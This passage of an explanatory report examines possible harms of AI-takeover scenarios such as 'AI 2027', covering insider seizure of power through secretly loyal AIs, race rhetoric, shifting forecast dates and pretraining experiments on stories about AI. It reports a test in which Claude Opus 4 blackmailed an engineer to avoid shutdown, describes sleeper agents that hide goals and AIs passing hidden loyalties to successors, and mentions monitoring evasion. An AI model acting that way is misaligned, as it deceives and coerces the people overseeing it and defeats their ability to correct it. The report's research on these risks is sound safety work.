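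The worry is not new. AI Futures Project quotes an old email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, warned against a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". The email emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. There is also some technical evidence. Forethought points out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AIs that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a developer can hide a goal in a model, but not that the goal would survive as each model designed the next, which Kastner's story requires.

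### Which remedies overlap

| Remedy | Against a scheming AI | Against gradual disempowerment | Against seizure of power by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train AIs to do what their developers intend | Removes the cause | Not enough, since obedient AIs can still replace people | Could make it easier |
| Let outsiders see what companies build and how they use it | Could expose the AI | Shows how quickly AI is replacing people | Could expose the plot |
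| Prevent anyone from switching off monitoring alone | Helps if the AI works through an employee | Little use | Blocks a crucial step |
| Combine all AI projects into one | Removes some pressure to race | Little use | Gives a plotter only one project to capture |
| Share the income from AI widely | Little use | Reduces people's dependence on wages | Little use |

Openness helps in all three columns, though on its own it wouldn't stop employers from replacing people. The first row is more awkward, because Kastner's story assumes that alignment succeeds.

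AI Futures Project thinks a government that was worried enough could stop insiders from making AIs loyal to themselves considerably more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It recommends early transparency and, later, tamper-proof monitoring of everyone at an AI company, including the chief executive. It also suggests requiring the models a company uses internally to follow the same written rules as its other models, so that nobody has a private version that never refuses a request.

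An AI that secretly serves its developer's chief executive looks the same from outside as one that secretly serves itself. Each hides a goal and tries to pass it on to its successor, so a test that revealed one might reveal the other. Someone plotting to use an AI this way couldn't tell the two apart either, so he wouldn't know whether it was loyal to him or was only using him until it no longer needed him. AI Futures Project hopes this uncertainty will deter some people from trying.

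### Could a story about a race encourage one?

The chief executive in Kastner's scenario holds off government oversight by talking about "the race with China". *AI 2027* could give real companies the same excuse. In that story China steals a model and stays close behind, so a reader might conclude that America should hurry. Richard Ngo made a similar criticism of *AI 2040*.

*AI 2027* answers the charge that its writers want the forecast to come true. A footnote mentions people who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". It also says the writers hope the events they describe won't happen. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a defender cites this footnote and Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety. The critic, SE Gyges, replies that someone can leave a company over one serious disagreement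 and still share most of its assumptions.

The story may not have the effect its authors hope for. In the race ending, both countries lose, but a reader can believe the part about China and not the part about Agent-4. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the whole scenario as "speculative science fiction".

Talk of a race was common before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Around the time of Donald Trump's inauguration that January, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed a message to him saying that America "must win the AI war", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. Lawfare quotes lobbyists who used the race as an argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. These lobbyists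 had their own reasons for making the argument and didn't need to get it from a scenario.

There is little evidence of how these stories affect individual readers. The Irish Examiner reported that in May 2025 JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* while discussing the arms race with China, but that doesn't show that the story made him keener to race.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes an article, published on the mainstream Chinese platforms Sina Finance and The Paper, that left everything to do with China out of its timeline, including the race. The article couldn't have encouraged its readers to race, but they also wouldn't have learned from it that the Chinese leader in the story asks for a treaty.

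*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) questions whether AI development is an arms race, since a country that goes fast doesn't clearly benefit, even if it cares only about itself. The title suggests a comparison with two cities racing to be first to drag a wooden horse through their gates. *AI 2027* supports this point, because America stays ahead in the race ending and gets Agent-5. The fear that the scenario encourages a race is therefore reasonable but unproven. Confirming it would require finding a company or government that sped up because of the story.

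### What happens when the dates pass?

Another fear is that people will stop listening to warnings about AI if the predicted dates pass without a disaster. Press coverage in January 2026, after the *AI 2027* team had moved its forecasts later, suggests how this might happen. The Irish Examiner's headline described an expert as delaying the "possible destruction of humanity", which made a revised forecast sound like a postponed event, but the article explained that 2027 had only been a "most likely" guess. It also reported that Sam Altman wanted OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so Kokotajlo was not the only person with an early date in mind.

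But no date had passed yet, since 2027 was still a year away. The article treated a revised forecast almost as a failed one.

The critics it quoted mostly objected to things other than the dates, and might have done so even if the team had not changed them. Gary Marcus called some of the scenario's conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, doubted that armed forces could easily fit a superintelligent computer into strategic plans they had built up over 20 years.

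The coverage is evidence of mockery, but measuring a loss of trust would have required asking the same people before and after. Kokotajlo still testified in the Senate that September, so he hadn't lost all his credibility. By then the forecasts were moving earlier again, which may have created a different problem, since a casual reader could conclude that the forecasters change the date whenever they are asked.

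A better test will come if 2027 ends without superhuman AI, because the year is in the title of *AI 2027* and few people will remember the authors' caveats. This danger appears in the scenario's plot, where people ignore warnings about Agent-5 because earlier scares came to nothing.

### Can AI learn treachery from stories?

In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story, a neural network turns on humanity partly because it has read about an AI that did so. Real models also learn from internet text, which includes takeover stories and arguments about them. Researchers have studied this harm in experiments, unlike the other two.

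Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a fairly small language model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved badly for one version and well for the other. These documents included fake news articles, research papers and science fiction.

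The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a short situation and offering a choice between a good and a bad action. Claude had written the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, based on Agent-4, the model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The added documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers used the rest to test whether the effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

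| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad AIs had a small effect that didn't carry over to new situations. Random guessing would produce the bad choice 50% of the time, so even the worst result was about the same as chance. The documents about good AIs had a much larger effect, which did carry over.

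All four models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given text about good AIs. The model given text about bad AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But they also found that some ways of adding the bad examples later in pretraining caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

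The experiment shows that text about AI can change a model's choices, but it is weak evidence about the effect of any single story. The bad-AI documents in the main stage of training came to about 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 75,000 copies of a 50,000-word story. The filter removed most discussion of AI, not only the frightening parts, so the improvement in the second row can't all be attributed to removing takeover stories. The models were also far weaker than the best current ones, and choosing an answer is much easier than carrying out a plot.

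Anthropic has tested the effect of good stories on larger models. In one test scenario, for example, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to blackmail an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think that Claude's safety training had not covered such situations well enough, so it fell back on what it had learned from internet text about how AIs behave. In one of the tests, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

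The researchers trained models on stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on such stories and a large set of documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvements from the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

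Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported the company's explanation for the blackmail, which goes beyond what its experiments showed. Anthropic showed that good stories help, but it didn't test the effect of removing the hostile ones. Tice and colleagues varied both kinds and found that adding more bad examples usually did little. It is therefore plausible but unproven that takeover stories make today's leading models dangerous.

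Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Agent-4's goals begin to go wrong in this way, and removing every takeover story would not solve that problem.

Tice and colleagues think developers may still want to filter some material from training data, such as detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect monitoring. A scenario that described such methods in detail could therefore do harm even if no model imitated its villain. For most other material, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it, so a scenario could still show an AI being tempted.
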